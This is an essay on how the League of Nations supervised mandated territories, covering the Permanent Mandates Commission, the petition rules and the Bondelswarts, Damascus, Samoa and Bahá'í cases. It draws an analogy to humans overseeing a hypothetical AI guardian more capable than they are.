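# International supervision of mandates and trusteeships, and oversight of a more capable AI guardian

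## Guardians, supervisors and what counts as a forced exit

From 1920 to 1994, several states governed other peoples' territories under international supervision. This began under the League of Nations, the world organisation founded by the victors of the First World War. A mandate was a territory that Germany or the Ottoman Empire had lost in that war and that another state, the mandatory power, governed on the League's behalf. An advisory body of experts, the Permanent Mandates Commission (the Commission), examined the mandatory powers' annual reports. After the Second World War, the United Nations replaced the League. Most of the remaining mandates became trust territories, the states that governed them became administering authorities, and a UN organ, the Trusteeship Council, supervised them.

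The historian Susan Pedersen, speaking in the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), counted fourteen mandated territories and seven mandatory powers. Some of those powers were empires with large armies, while neither of the two supervising bodies commanded troops or could fine anyone. The supervisors' tools were reports, petitions (complaints and requests from inhabitants or others) and publicity. To judge whether these tools ever made a state leave a territory it wanted to keep, we need a few terms and a fairly strict test.

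### Power held in trust

The idea of governing in trust is much older than the League. In *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, the British politician Edmund Burke urged the House of Commons to take the government of India away from the East India Company, a trading company that by Burke's figures had an army of sixty thousand and ruled thirty million people. Burke granted that the company had bought its powers honestly. But he argued that all political power over other people reduces their natural equality, so whoever holds it must ultimately use it for their benefit. That makes the power a trust, which means that its holder must account to somebody and that the trust ends if the holder strays far enough from its purpose.

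Burke wanted the company to account to Parliament. Parliament had granted the company its powers, and Burke thought only Parliament could grasp the size of the abuse and pass a law to correct it.

A guardian holds power over others and is supposed to use it for their good. The people it governs are the ward. The supervisor is the body to which the guardian must account, and it need not be the ward. Indians, for example, had no seats in Burke's House of Commons. The words come from family law, where an adult looks after an orphan's property and a court can check the accounts. *The Mandates System* (1945), written for the League of Nations by its official P. M. Anker, also compares the mandatory powers to guardians in civil law.

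A ward has a guardian because somebody, often somebody with a stake in the decision, has judged it too weak to run its own affairs. The same weakness stops it from getting rid of a bad guardian. A small child cannot sue, and a conquered island cannot outvote or outfight the state that holds it. Without a third party to supervise the guardian, the ward can rely only on the guardian's conscience.

At Berlin in 1885, the colonial powers bound themselves to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes" of Africa, and in 1900 the US President called the Filipinos "the wards of the nation". Anker points out in the League of Nations study that no higher authority existed to hear claims about the Berlin promises, and that nobody had thought of setting up a permanent body to check that the powers kept them.

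A supervisor can sympathize too much with either the ward or the guardian. At the Paris Peace Conference, US President Woodrow Wilson said that the ward must have some way of expressing itself and that the body that listens must "not be carried away by its sympathies", according to the U.S. State Department's *Secretary's Notes of a Conversation Held at Mr. Pichon's Room* (1919). Wilson seems to have been thinking of sympathy with the ward, but sympathy with the guardian turned out to be at least as serious a risk. Pedersen told the interviewer Timothy Shenk, in *Booked*, that a commitment to protect a people can turn into keeping it weak enough to need protection. Her example is Western Samoa, where the Commission sided with New Zealand against a popular movement for self-government.

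### The bargain of 1919

By the end of the war Allied troops occupied most of the territories in question, and the states that had sent them wanted to annex the land. On 24 January 1919 the leaders in Paris agreed that Germany would not get its colonies back. The U.S. State Department's *Secretary's Notes of a Conversation Held in M. Pichon's Room* (1919) record that the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, then set out the choice between trusteeship for the League and "frank annexation". He said Britain itself could accept trusteeship. The self-governing British dominions asked for annexation. Australia claimed the German part of New Guinea, an island 82 miles from the Australian mainland at its nearest, as a matter of survival. New Zealand claimed Samoa, and South Africa claimed the desert colony of South West Africa, today's Namibia.

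Wilson opposed annexing colonies. The fifth of his Fourteen Points, the peace terms he published in 1918, required only that the interests of colonial populations have "equal weight" with the claims of governments. But *No Annexations*, a press report from Paris, reported that he declared the Fourteen Points, which the Allies had accepted, to include the principle of no annexation.

The solution came from the South African general Jan Smuts, who had proposed in December 1918 that the League inherit the lands of the fallen empires in Eastern Europe and the Near East and appoint single states to govern those that could not yet govern themselves. The League would keep ultimate control, and the inhabitants could appeal to it against gross abuses. Wilson added the German colonies, which Smuts had left out. A few weeks later, Smuts argued in Paris that the plan did not suit South West Africa.

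On 30 January Lloyd George offered a compromise. Everything the Allies had conquered from the two empires would come under mandate, but some mandates would be much looser than others. The dominions accepted it grudgingly, and Wilson accepted it provisionally. It became *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, the League's founding treaty, under which the well-being and development of these peoples form a "sacred trust". Each mandatory power had to send the League an annual report, and a permanent commission was to examine the reports and advise the League's Council. The article does not include Smuts's right of appeal.

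Article 22 sorted the territories into three classes, which people soon called A, B and C:

- **A mandates** covered former Ottoman lands such as Syria, under France. The League provisionally recognised them as independent nations, and the mandatory power was to give advice and assistance until they could stand alone.
- **B mandates** covered most of Germany's African colonies, for example Tanganyika, under Britain. Here the mandatory power ran the administration itself, on conditions that included a ban on the slave trade and equal trading rights for other League members.
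- **C mandates** covered South West Africa, under South Africa, and the Pacific islands. The mandatory power could govern them under its own laws as "integral portions of its territory", with safeguards for the inhabitants.

Only the paragraph on A mandates mentions independence. Anker interpreted all three classes of mandate as temporary, because a people "not yet able" to stand by itself will presumably be able to one day. That is a reasonable reading, but the article sets no date or procedure for ending a mandate, and it does not expressly allow the League to dismiss a mandatory power. Lloyd George thought some of the more advanced territories might not be ready for a century.

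Robert Lansing, Wilson's Secretary of State at Paris, attacked the mandate system in his 1921 memoir, *The Peace Negotiations*. He called it "a subterfuge which deceived no one" for disguising the spoils of war. He argued that it also saved the victors money, because Germany could have asked them to set the value of annexed colonies against its war indemnity but could hardly do so with mandates. He wrote that the League's right to supervise a Great Power would be "nominal". Lansing had opposed mandates from the start and wrote before the Commission had any record to judge, so this is a prediction from an opponent. He was largely right about who would get the territories. The Allies chose the mandatory powers without the League, and New Guinea, Samoa and South West Africa each went to the dominion that had asked to annex it.

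### Weaker in force, in information or in understanding

Lansing's objection was about force. A supervisor is weaker in force when the guardian can refuse its demands without much consequence, and the League was plainly in this position. *A World Made Safe for Empire*, Udi Greenberg's review of Pedersen's history of the mandates, describes a Commission with no economic, military or political power, whose main business was to expose and shame. It could hope that a scandal would stir up voters in Paris or London, and that governments cared what other Europeans thought of them, which they quite often did.

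A supervisor can also know less than the guardian, who is present and controls most of the information that gets out. The League had this weakness too, because the Commission worked mainly from reports that the mandatory powers wrote about themselves and had no right to visit the territories.

Weakness in understanding differs from a lack of information. Suppose a guardian plans a dam that will flood forty villages. A supervisor that lacks information never learns about the flooding, while one that lacks understanding has the complete plans but cannot work out from them that the villages will flood. More documents will not help the second supervisor. Petitions may not help either, at least until the water rises, since the villagers may be no better at reading the plans.

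On this last count the League did fairly well, because the Commission's members could follow what the guardian was doing. Most were former colonial officials, and the most prominent, Frederick Lugard, had governed British Nigeria. If they had honest figures on taxes or forced labour, they knew what the figures meant. But they often didn't understand what the wards themselves wanted. Pedersen told Shenk that the members were bewildered when the Samoans kept petitioning for self-government after the Commission had turned them down.

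An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI system, more capable than humans, that holds authority over human affairs on their behalf. Humans would be its wards and perhaps also its supervisors. If the system were far more capable, they would have less force, information and understanding than it. Researchers on scalable oversight try to develop methods that let a weaker overseer, human or machine, reliably supervise a more capable AI system. They work mostly on the gap in understanding.

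### A test for forced exits

Guardians leave for all sorts of reasons. They lose wars, run short of money or change their minds, and a departure soon after a critical report proves very little. A forced exit, in the sense that matters here, is a departure that the guardian resisted and that would not have happened then without the supervisor's pressure. Five conditions make this something one can check:

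1. The guardian wanted to stay and could have.
2. The supervisor called for it to go.
3. It gave up real control and not only the title.
4. It would have stayed longer without the supervisor's pressure.
5. No stronger party supplied the force.

If an exit meets all five conditions, the supervisor alone forced it. If it meets only the first four, the supervisor forced it with others' help.

"Could have" in the first condition means that the guardian still had the troops, money and control of the territory it needed to carry on. If an ally threatened to cut off its loans, the guardian could still have stayed and lost the loans. It could not have stayed if its army had just lost the territory.

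The condition about real control is there because a state can grant independence and still keep most of what it cared about. Greenberg describes how Europeans kept managing former colonies through international companies and administrative agreements while local strongmen handled the politics. If the supervisor secures only legal sovereignty, it has achieved something worthwhile, but the guardian has not really left.

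Whether the guardian would have stayed longer without a supervisor is the hardest thing to establish. Its private plans are useful evidence, especially any departure date it had in mind before the pressure began. So is what the same state did in the same years in its ordinary colonies, which had no international supervision. Pedersen, in the Toynbee Prize Foundation interview, said that mandatory powers did not as a rule govern mandates differently or better than colonies, which makes the colonies a fair comparison. If a state left its mandate and a neighbouring colony in the same year, supervision probably did not determine the date, unless the quarrel over the mandate had also made the colony harder to keep.

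In an invented case, a country called Norland governs the island of Tavia, where it has a naval base and a profitable phosphate mine. Its garrison faces no serious revolt. In the tenth year the supervisor calls on Norland to leave. Norland's cabinet, which privately plans to stay until year thirty, refuses. For four years the supervisor publishes the islanders' petitions and questions Norland's envoys in open session. In year fourteen the cabinet gives in, recording in its minutes that the yearly embarrassment now outweighs the island's value. The troops leave, and an island government takes over the mine, the harbour, the treasury and the police. No other state has threatened Norland. All five conditions hold, so the supervisor alone forced Norland out.

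Suppose instead that in year thirteen a much bigger ally, prompted by the supervisor's campaign, warns Norland that it will get no more loans until it leaves Tavia. Norland would still have stayed longer without the supervisor, but a stronger party applied the force, so this is a forced exit with others' help. If the ally wanted the base for itself and would have made the same threat that year anyway, the supervisor's pressure made no difference and the supervisor gets no credit.

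Or suppose that Norland hands over the flag and the parliament building but keeps the base, the mine and a veto over the budget. It then still controls the territory. If the phosphate was running out and the cabinet had decided to leave in year fourteen before the supervisor said anything, Norland no longer wanted to stay. If the islanders had beaten the garrison, they, rather than the supervisor, made it impossible for Norland to stay. And if the supervisor had thought the islanders unready and pressed Norland to remain, Norland left against the supervisor's wishes.

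## How the League of Nations supervised mandates, 1920–1939

The League's Council, a small body of government representatives, officially supervised the mandates. It also handled most of the League's other business, so it left the detailed work to the Permanent Mandates Commission. The Commission read the reports, questioned the mandatory powers and drafted criticism, but only the Council could make decisions.

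The Covenant did not specify how far supervision should go. In August 1920 the Belgian representative, Paul Hymans, told the Council that it could check only whether each mandatory power kept within its legal authority, or also whether the power governed in the inhabitants' interest. Hymans recommended the broader approach, and the Council adopted it. He also urged "extreme prudence", so that supervision would not make the mandatory powers' task harder. Anker similarly argued in the League of Nations study that the League should supervise thoroughly but without mistrust, because a mandate implies confidence in whoever holds it.

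### The members of the Commission

The Commission first met in October 1921, with nine members. Most members had to come from states without mandates. Five of the first nine came from Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and Sweden, and the other four from Belgium, Britain, France and Japan, which held mandates. William Rappard, who was Swiss, became an "extraordinary member" at the end of 1924, and in 1927 the Council added a tenth seat so that a German could join.

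The Council chose the Commission's members for their personal competence. While in office, they could not hold any post that made them directly dependent on a government, which ruled out serving officials and army officers but not, for example, university professors. The International Labour Organisation could send an expert when the Commission discussed labour.

These rules kept governments from giving members orders, but members still had ties to colonial rule. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service, listed the members in the mid-1920s. The Italian chairman, Marquis Theodoli, had been a junior colonial minister, and his Dutch deputy, D. F. W. van Rees, had helped to run the Dutch East Indies. Of the nine countries first represented, only Sweden had no colonies. Britain's Under-Secretary for the Colonies in 1926 was a former Commission member who had since appeared before his old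 colleagues to answer for British territories.

### From questionnaire to Council resolution

Each year's work began with a questionnaire, which the Commission wrote in different versions for A, B and C mandates. The mandatory powers were supposed to organise their annual reports around it, and they also had to attach the full text of new laws. Not all of them complied at once. The League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Fifth (Extraordinary) Session of the Commission* (1924) records that France promised to follow the questionnaire for Syria from the next year.

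Many reports came late. The Commission eventually set 20 May as the deadline for most territories, so that members could read the reports before the summer session. Östen Undén, the Swedish representative who presented the Commission's work to the Council, complained in the League of Nations' *Permanent Mandates Commission, 7th Session* (1925) that the delays had worsened in the three months since he last raised them. He proposed that a power expecting to be late should tell the League in advance.

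A section of the League's secretariat collected parliamentary debates, scientific studies and newspaper articles for the Commission's members, so they had some material that the mandatory powers had not supplied. The section's director told them, however, that such documents could never be the only basis for action.

The Commission then questioned a representative of each mandatory power about its report. Over two weeks in the autumn of 1924, it held 25 meetings on eight reports, including six on Palestine and two on Syria. Britain sent Sir Herbert Samuel, who was governing Palestine as High Commissioner, while Australia and New Zealand sent their High Commissioners in London, who were in effect ambassadors. The Commission much preferred people who had run the territory, and the Council asked the powers to send them where possible. Such people could answer detailed questions that a diplomat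 often could not, but this meant the best-informed witness was usually the official whose work the Commission was judging.

After the representative left, the members drafted their observations and sent them first to him, so that he could attach a reply, and then to the Council. The observations were polite. The Commission wrote, for example, that it "would be glad" to have figures on infant deaths, or that it "hopes" the next report will describe the religious courts. Anker explains that a request for information was sometimes a discreet criticism. When the Commission found in 1924 that a French customs rule in Syria broke the mandate's guarantee of equal trade, it noted the representative's promise to mention this to his government.

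The Council usually adopted the Commission's conclusions and asked the mandatory power to act on them. The League published the reports, the observations, the replies and the minutes, which came to some 8,000 pages over 37 sessions. The Assembly, where all League members sat, also debated the mandates every year, usually because the Norwegian delegation proposed it. Its resolutions expressed wishes rather than orders.

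The Commission described its job as both supervision and co-operation, and in 1926 it admitted that the two could be hard to combine. If it had only to supervise, it would naturally propose visits and inquiries in every difficult case, whereas helping the mandatory powers would call for lavish praise and keeping its criticisms to itself. In practice it tried to criticise without weakening a government's authority over the people it ruled.

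### The rules for petitions

The Council created a petition procedure in January 1923. Inhabitants of a mandated territory had to send petitions through the mandatory power, which could add its comments before passing them on. People elsewhere could write to the Commission's chairman, who set aside anything he thought trivial and asked the mandatory power to respond to the rest.

The Commission could refuse a petition on several grounds, including these:

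- It was anonymous.
- It repeated a recent petition without important new information.
- It concerned a dispute that the courts could hear, or appealed against a court's decision.
- Its complaint was itself incompatible with the Covenant or the mandate, for example because it rejected the mandate's terms.

These rules were demanding for petitioners, who had to sign any complaint against the local government and hand it to that same government. Anker defends the arrangement as a way to discourage slander and protect the delicate position of the mandatory powers. It at least let the Commission read the complaint and the answer together, but sometimes there was hardly an answer. In its letter forwarding a long Arab petition in 1924, Britain said only that it was not responsible for the contents. The next year, Undén asked the powers to indicate whether they agreed with the petitioners on important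 points.

The ban on complaints against the mandate mattered most in Palestine. The mandate there required Britain to develop self-government and also to help establish a "national home" for the Jewish people, as Britain had promised in the Balfour Declaration of 1917. Most of the population was Arab and opposed the national home. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Find Arab Demand for Parliamentary Government Against Mandate* reported that the Commission would not consider telegrams from Arabs in Chile and Paris against the Balfour Declaration, because they attacked the terms of the mandate. The Commission's position was consistent, since its job was to see that Britain carried out the mandate and it had no authority to rewrite it. It therefore could not consider the complaint these petitioners cared about most.

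### The Palestine Arab Congress petitions, 1925–1926

The Executive Committee of the Palestine Arab Congress, which claimed to speak for the country's Arabs, had already petitioned once, in 1924. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *What the Permanent Mandates Commission Recommended to the League Council*, the Commission heard Samuel deny some of the alleged abuses and explain others, and recommended no action. It declined to discuss the protests against the mandate but said it would consider complaints about specific points.

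On 12 April 1925 they sent a detailed petition. They objected to the administration's electricity concessions to the Zionist engineer Pinhas Rutenberg, which they said were given without proper public notice. They also complained about a concession that made salt expensive, a lease of land at Kabbara where 75 families had claims, the closing of a Muslim cemetery, police brutality, Jewish immigration and the lack of elected government. The British replied to each point.

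The Spanish member, Leopoldo Palacios, had to report on the petition to his colleagues. He found the British explanations inadequate and in October 1925 proposed that the Commission consider visiting Palestine, as the petitioners had suggested.

Theodoli supported the principle. He thought the Commission could ask the Council to send a mission wherever the ordinary sources of information fell short, and that such visits would benefit the inhabitants and the mandatory power as well as the Commission. The Portuguese member, Alfredo Freire d'Andrade, argued that if the Council could send commissioners to independent countries, as it had just done to look into a dispute between Greece and Bulgaria, it could surely send them to a mandate.

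Van Rees agreed that the lack of any right to investigate on the spot was a weakness, but he did not believe an inquiry could be limited to one grievance. He thought it would spread to the whole of British policy and damage the local government's prestige, especially in a disturbed country, and he doubted that it would achieve much. Rappard said that his own trip to Palestine had entirely changed his point of view, but he still opposed a formal proposal by the whole Commission because he expected it to cause "an explosion of feeling".

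Lugard, the British member, called the idea "quite impracticable". He argued that it would turn the Commission into a court of inquiry with the mandatory power as defendant, which no power would accept. He would allow an inquiry into a specific matter, such as a disputed frontier or a punitive action, but only if the Council appointed it.

Rappard's remark is fairly strong evidence that visits would help, since he had read the same papers as everyone else and the country still surprised him. But the members could not agree and postponed a decision. They told the Council they doubted they could make an adequate recommendation from written documents, even with a British representative there to explain them. In December 1925 Undén replied that the Council wanted only the best judgment the Commission could form from the information it had, and the Council agreed. Palacios took this to mean that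 the Commission could use no other source.

The British government was no keener on visits by the Commission. In March 1926, a member of Parliament asked whether Britain would welcome them. The Colonial Secretary, Leo Amery, answered that Britain had "nothing to conceal" but would give no opinion until the Council had studied the question (Hansard, 1926).

In May 1926 the Arab Executive petitioned again. Its secretary, Jamal Husseini, wrote that under the Turks, Palestinians had elected their mayors and sent members to the parliament in Constantinople, while under the British the mayors were appointed and there was no parliament. Britain had offered a legislative council, but by his count its officials and Jewish members would have outvoted the ten elected Arabs. He asked for a national government in which Arabs and Jews had seats in proportion to their numbers.

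The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Ninth Session* (1926) show how the case ended. Palacios reported in June that Britain had not sent the documents it had promised on the Rutenberg concessions. He found the two sides' accounts of Kabbara contradictory, and wrote that it was hard to judge such matters confidently "from a distance". The Commission then questioned Colonel Stewart Symes, the administration's Chief Secretary, and adopted its conclusions on 25 June.

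It sided with Britain on the Rutenberg concessions, though it wanted more publicity for such deals in future. It noted "with satisfaction" what Symes had told it about Kabbara. It found that the complaints about the police and prisons no longer had any foundation, although Britain had conceded that investigators had confirmed the facts in one or two cases. It repeated its earlier recommendation that immigration should match what the land could absorb. It did not answer the demand for a national government, and merely welcomed Symes's statement that Arabs were becoming more willing to co-operate.

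Some of these findings may have been right, but the Commission had no way to check them. After fourteen months, it settled most of the disputed facts by accepting the accused government's word.

The Council did sometimes send people to mandated territories. It sent commissions to study Iraq's frontiers with Turkey in 1924 and with Syria in 1931. Another went to Jerusalem in 1930 to settle Jewish and Muslim claims at the Wailing Wall. In 1936 the Council sent three observers to Alexandretta, a Syrian district that Turkey also had an interest in, and in 1937 it sent a commission to organise elections there. Most of these cases began as disputes, often with a neighbouring state, that the parties themselves had brought to the Council. None of the missions was a general inspection of how a mandatory power governed, so the practice roughly followed the line Lugard had drawn in 1925.

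### The fight over hearing petitioners, 1926–1927

The Commission could not go to petitioners, but it considered hearing them at its own meetings. In March 1926, while it was meeting in Rome, a Syrian delegation arrived and demanded to speak. The rules did not allow this, so one or two members met the Syrians privately. In June the Commission told the Council that it sometimes could not tell whether a petition was well founded, and that in those cases a hearing "might appear indispensable". It asked for the Council's views before recommending anything. At about the same time, the Commission submitted a much longer questionnaire.

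The Council discussed both in September. The British and French foreign ministers, Austen Chamberlain and Aristide Briand, accused the Commission of exceeding its powers, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. Van Rees answered that such criticism could make the Commission's work impossible. The Council decided to ask the mandatory powers for their opinions.

The mandatory powers all opposed hearings. They argued that letting a petitioner and a government present their cases before the Commission would turn it into a court, weaken the government's authority, and attract people who wanted disorder more than redress. Britain called hearings "dangerous and useless" in a memorandum that the Jewish Telegraphic Agency summarised. It said it could not understand why written documents were not enough to show whether a petition was sound, although the Commission had explained why a year earlier in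 connection with Palestine.

The House of Commons debated the matter in December (Hansard, 1926). William Wedgwood Benn opened by attacking the government's stance, and pointed out that the Commission could not gather its own information in the territories and had to rely on reports and cross-examination. Hilton Young, who supported the British position, warned that a hostile state could pay agents to stir up petitions. He also thought that colonial subjects would see whoever judged their governor as the real sovereign. Another member worried that the mandatory powers on the Council might trade favours by helping to hide each other's embarrassments.

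Young's point about authority has some merit, because colonial governments did depend on prestige. But people could also see from written petitions and published criticism that the governor had someone above him, and the mandatory powers had accepted both. A hearing would have given petitioners a chance to answer the government's version, which they rarely had under the written procedure.

The powers disagreed more over the questionnaire. Critics counted 230 questions, on matters from forced labour to officials' pensions. France had no objection in principle, Japan found the questionnaire rather too detailed, and Belgium said the Commission needed wide discretion over what it asked. Britain objected most strongly. In December the Council sent the questionnaire back to the Commission for reconsideration, according to the New Zealand Herald's *League and Mandates* (1926).

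In March 1927 the Council decided there was "no occasion to modify the procedure" on petitions. It left open the possibility of an exceptional procedure if the usual means failed in a particular case. Members could still meet petitioners privately.

### Votes, missing powers and the court clause

The Council's voting rules gave the mandatory powers a strong position in these arguments. With few exceptions, its decisions needed the agreement of every member present. In March 1926, Brazil alone delayed a permanent seat for Germany by opposing it. Britain, France and Japan had permanent seats, and a mandatory power without a seat could attend when the Council discussed its territory.

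Lawyers later disagreed about whether a mandatory power's own vote counted in the League Council. If it did, the power could block a censure, an inspection or a new right for petitioners. South Africa maintained that the Council had needed absolute unanimity, including the mandatory power's consent, but Judge Hersch Lauterpacht disputed this in a separate opinion at the International Court of Justice in 1955. Either way, one mandatory power could usually expect support from another, and the Council tended to look for wording that the power concerned would accept.

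The Commission could send recommendations to a mandatory power only through the Council. It could not impose penalties, so if a power ignored a recommendation, the Commission could only raise it again the following year and publish the power's answer. The League's members never agreed that the Council could revoke a mandate, and the question became urgent when South Africa later refused supervision.

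The mandates contained one route to a binding decision. If a mandatory power and another League member disagreed about the meaning or application of a mandate and could not settle the dispute by negotiation, it went to the Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague. The inhabitants could not use this clause because it was open only to states, and in Palestine and Syria the mandatory power also controlled the territory's foreign relations.

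The one well-known case from the League's lifetime concerned Euripides Mavrommatis, a businessman and Greek subject to whom the Ottoman authorities had granted concessions in 1914 to supply Jerusalem with water and electricity. Greece sued Britain in the Permanent Court of International Justice in May 1924. According to the Court's first judgment in the case, Greece claimed that the government of Palestine had refused since 1921 to recognise his rights in full. Britain objected that the Court had no jurisdiction, but the Court decided that it did. The Brazilian judge Epitácio Pessoa dissented, arguing that a foreign authority should step in only where states cannot settle a dispute themselves.

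The Court gave a second judgment in March 1925, and Britain and Greece then negotiated over how to adapt the concessions to new conditions. When the talks broke down, Greece returned to the Court to seek damages. In October 1927 the Court ruled by seven votes to four that it had no jurisdiction over the new claim (Permanent Court of International Justice, 1927).

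## What League supervision changed and failed to change, 1922–1939

The League could question a mandatory power and publish its answers. To judge whether this changed how the powers governed, we have to compare what they did afterwards with what they would have done anyway. The first serious test came in May 1922, when the Commission had met only once.

### The Bondelswarts, 1922–1923

The Bondelswarts were a small and very poor people in the south of South West Africa. They hated a dog tax that the South African Administrator, Gysbert Hofmeyr, had imposed to push Africans into working for white farmers. They also wanted him to recognise Jacobus Christian, who had returned from exile without permission, as their chief. When a group of them stopped the police from arresting another returned exile, Hofmeyr made himself commander-in-chief and sent about 400 men against them with machine guns,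 cannon and aeroplanes.

The anthropologist Robert Gordon, in *Performing South‑west African Expertise in Geneva*, puts the dead at about 100 men, women and children out of a population of 500 to 600. *High Treason* (Gordon 2022) gives a figure of more than 115, with two dead on the government side. By either count, the attack killed roughly a fifth of the Bondelswarts.

According to Hansard (1922), a British member of Parliament asked about reports that a single plane had dropped forty bombs on the Bondelswarts of South West Africa. Winston Churchill, the Colonial Secretary, replied that South Africa held the mandate. The League's Assembly welcomed South Africa's promise of a full and impartial inquiry and asked the Permanent Mandates Commission to report on the affair.

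The three members of South Africa's inquiry conducted 124 interviews. Two found people living on the "extreme edge of destitution" and criticised the administration, while the third, a general, thought Hofmeyr had acted correctly. The Waikato Times' *African Native Revolt* (1923) reported the inquiry's opinion that the Bondelswarts should have been warned and given a chance to surrender before the bombing. Smuts, by then South Africa's prime minister, forwarded the findings to Geneva without endorsing them. He also sent Hofmeyr's rebuttal, along with Major Herbst, an official who had helped suppress the rising.

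Herbst told the Commission that his own government's inquiry was biased and unreliable. He had not brought the evidence given to the inquiry, although the Commission had repeatedly asked for it. The members let the Anti-Slavery Society write to them but decided not to hear it in person, partly because they doubted its impartiality. They also overlooked Christian's trial for high treason, held only weeks earlier. Gordon argues in *High Treason* that the court record refuted important parts of the official story.

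The Commission therefore had to judge South Africa almost entirely on South African documents. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Third Session* (1923) show that this badly divided the members. Freire d'Andrade complained that his colleagues were calling the evidence inadequate and then passing judgment on it. Pierre Orts, the Belgian member, replied that there was enough evidence for a judgment with reservations. Theodoli, the chairman, wanted to establish the principle that in a mandate the natives' interests came first and the whites' second. Orts objected that the Covenant contained no such ranking, and that South Africa could fairly ask where the Commission had found it.

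Theodoli then withdrew from the session, citing fatigue, and left a statement accusing the administration of a policy of "force rather than of persuasion" in the colonists' interests. D'Andrade also left a statement. He thought the attack had very probably stopped the rebellion from spreading, and he considered the charge of excessive severity "not proved".

The majority's report was harsh all the same. It blamed the rising on the dog tax, a branding law, and a vagrancy law under which the police could arrest Africans who owned too little livestock. It found that Hofmeyr had exaggerated the danger and put the rising down with "excessive severity". He had also left the Bondelswarts nobody higher to appeal to by leading the troops himself. The Council was much gentler, tracing the trouble to German rule and the war and deploring a "lack of comprehension on both sides".

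Very little happened to the people responsible. Herbst had already been promoted, and Hofmeyr kept his post for about three more years. The survivors got minimal relief and were advised to look for work. The main change was in how South Africa dealt with the Commission. In 1924 Hofmeyr went to Geneva with maps and photograph albums, and the Commission praised South Africa for being the first mandatory power to send its Administrator.

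His successors came too, and in 1928 one of them presented a book on the territory's peoples, written specially for the League. When Valentine Dannevig, the Norwegian member, later asked about the situation of native women, the South African representative referred her to the book. She answered that she had read it and that it did not cover the subject.

South Africa may also have become more careful with force. When the Basters of Rehoboth, a mixed-race community, defied the administration in 1925, troops surrounded their town and took its surrender without killing anyone. The earlier scandal probably gave Hofmeyr a reason for restraint, but the Basters also gave up without a fight.

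### Damascus and the session in Rome, 1925–1926

The next crisis involved France, a much stronger power. A revolt against French rule began in southern Syria in the summer of 1925 and reached Damascus in October, when French forces shelled and bombed the city for about two days. City officials counted more than 1,400 dead, while French figures were far lower.

Within weeks of the bombardment, France recalled its High Commissioner, General Maurice Sarrail, and replaced him with a civilian, Henry de Jouvenel. The Commission deserves little credit for that, because it did not examine the revolt until its special session in Rome in February and March 1926, and the bombardment had already caused an outcry in the foreign press and the French parliament. Still, the French government knew the session was coming, and its policy would be easier to defend once it had dismissed the man who carried it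 out.

Syrians at home and abroad sent the Commission many petitions. Its members criticised how France had governed before the revolt and found France's written account inadequate. But they accepted that France had to restore order, and they rejected the petitioners' demand to end the mandate.

Historians stress different parts of this verdict. Greenberg, in the review quoted earlier, writes that Sarrail was furious when the Commission told him he had no right to massacre rebels. Gallagher (2015), reviewing Pedersen's *The Guardians*, counts Syria among the places where the Commission sanctioned repression in the name of "civilisation". Both accounts can be true, since a supervisor can condemn a massacre and still want the rebels to lose. Any restraint the Commission's criticism placed on the French army was brief, because in May 1926, two months after the Rome session, French guns shelled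 the Maydan quarter of Damascus and killed hundreds more people.

### Close questions about Samoa

Samoa is better evidence for League supervision, at least at first. *New Zealand, the League of Nations, and the Mandate over Western Samoa* (Hassall, 2016) uses the League's archive to follow New Zealand's dealings with the Commission up to November 1927. It finds that members questioned almost everything, from the ownership of butchers' shops and a hotel to the interest on New Zealand's loans. They asked why Samoans could neither sit on the Legislative Council nor vote for its members, and whether unpaid road work, enforced by a £2 fine, was forced labour.

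Hassall concludes that New Zealand's attitude gradually shifted from imperialism to trusteeship under this scrutiny. Some of his evidence suggests that the League had an influence. In 1922 the Commission questioned New Zealand about the Chinese labourers it brought to Samoa under binding contracts. An ordinance of 1923 let them leave their employers, and illness among them soon fell. In 1926 an education conference in Wellington recommended policies the Commission had proposed.

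New Zealand also had its own reasons to change the labour system, which it called inherently dangerous and said it wanted to end. To show that the Commission's questions led to the change, a historian would need to know what ministers in Wellington said to each other. Pedersen, who used both League and government records, told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that the League's archive is "deceptive" on its own, because officials kept much of their strategy off the record.

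The members also missed the most important issue in Samoan politics. In 1921 the Fono of Faipule, a council of Samoan chiefs, had petitioned King George V for self-government, but Hassall found no mention of this in New Zealand's first report or in the members' questions. In November 1926 New Zealand's representative, Sir James Parr, called the past year "a most successful one from every point of view". A year later he returned to Geneva to explain the Mau, a mass movement against New Zealand's administration.

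Parr blamed Olaf Nelson, a wealthy trader of part-Samoan descent, for misleading a "simple and lovable race". He also told the Commission that giving every man in Samoa the vote would end stable government and the mandate. This was close to admitting that most Samoans wanted New Zealand out, but most members did not take it that way.

Nearly 8,000 Samoans, the great majority of the adult men, signed a petition for self-government. Nelson travelled to Geneva in 1928, but the Commission refused to hear him and sided with New Zealand. Pedersen told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that Samoa had near-universal literacy and a working economy, and that only Palacios, among the Commission's members, could see the Mau as something like the national movements of the Baltic or the Balkans. She attributes his colleagues' failure to see this to their views on race. Lugard, for instance, thought people of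 mixed descent, such as Nelson, were inherently degenerate.

On 28 December 1929, New Zealand police fired on a Mau procession in Apia. One policeman and as many as eleven Samoans died, including the movement's leader, Tupua Tamasese Lealofi III. New Zealand then hunted the Mau's supporters through the bush. Its policy changed substantially only after the Labour Party won the 1935 election. The new government recognised the Mau and let Nelson return from exile, changes that years of scrutiny in Geneva had not produced.

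### The Bahá'í houses in Baghdad

In September 1928 the Bahá'ís, a small religious minority in Iraq, petitioned about some houses in Baghdad. Their founder, Bahá'u'lláh, had lived there for eleven years in the nineteenth century, and they regarded the houses as sacred. They had kept quiet about this until the British mandate made them feel safe enough to repair the buildings. The repairs angered their Shia Muslim neighbours, and a Shia religious judge went to court to evict them.

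The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Fourteenth Session* (1928) record that King Faisal, fearing a riot, had the Bahá'ís evicted before the courts had decided. A lower court found for them, but the government kept the keys. The Court of Appeal then gave the property to the Shia claimants by four votes to one, with its British president dissenting.

Britain conceded to the Commission that the king had acted illegally and that the judgment was contrary to law and probably political. The Commission normally refused petitions against court decisions because it assumed that the courts in a mandated territory were impartial. Orts, who studied the case for his colleagues, argued that Britain's own evidence had disproved that assumption. The Commission agreed to consider the petition and found a "denial of justice".

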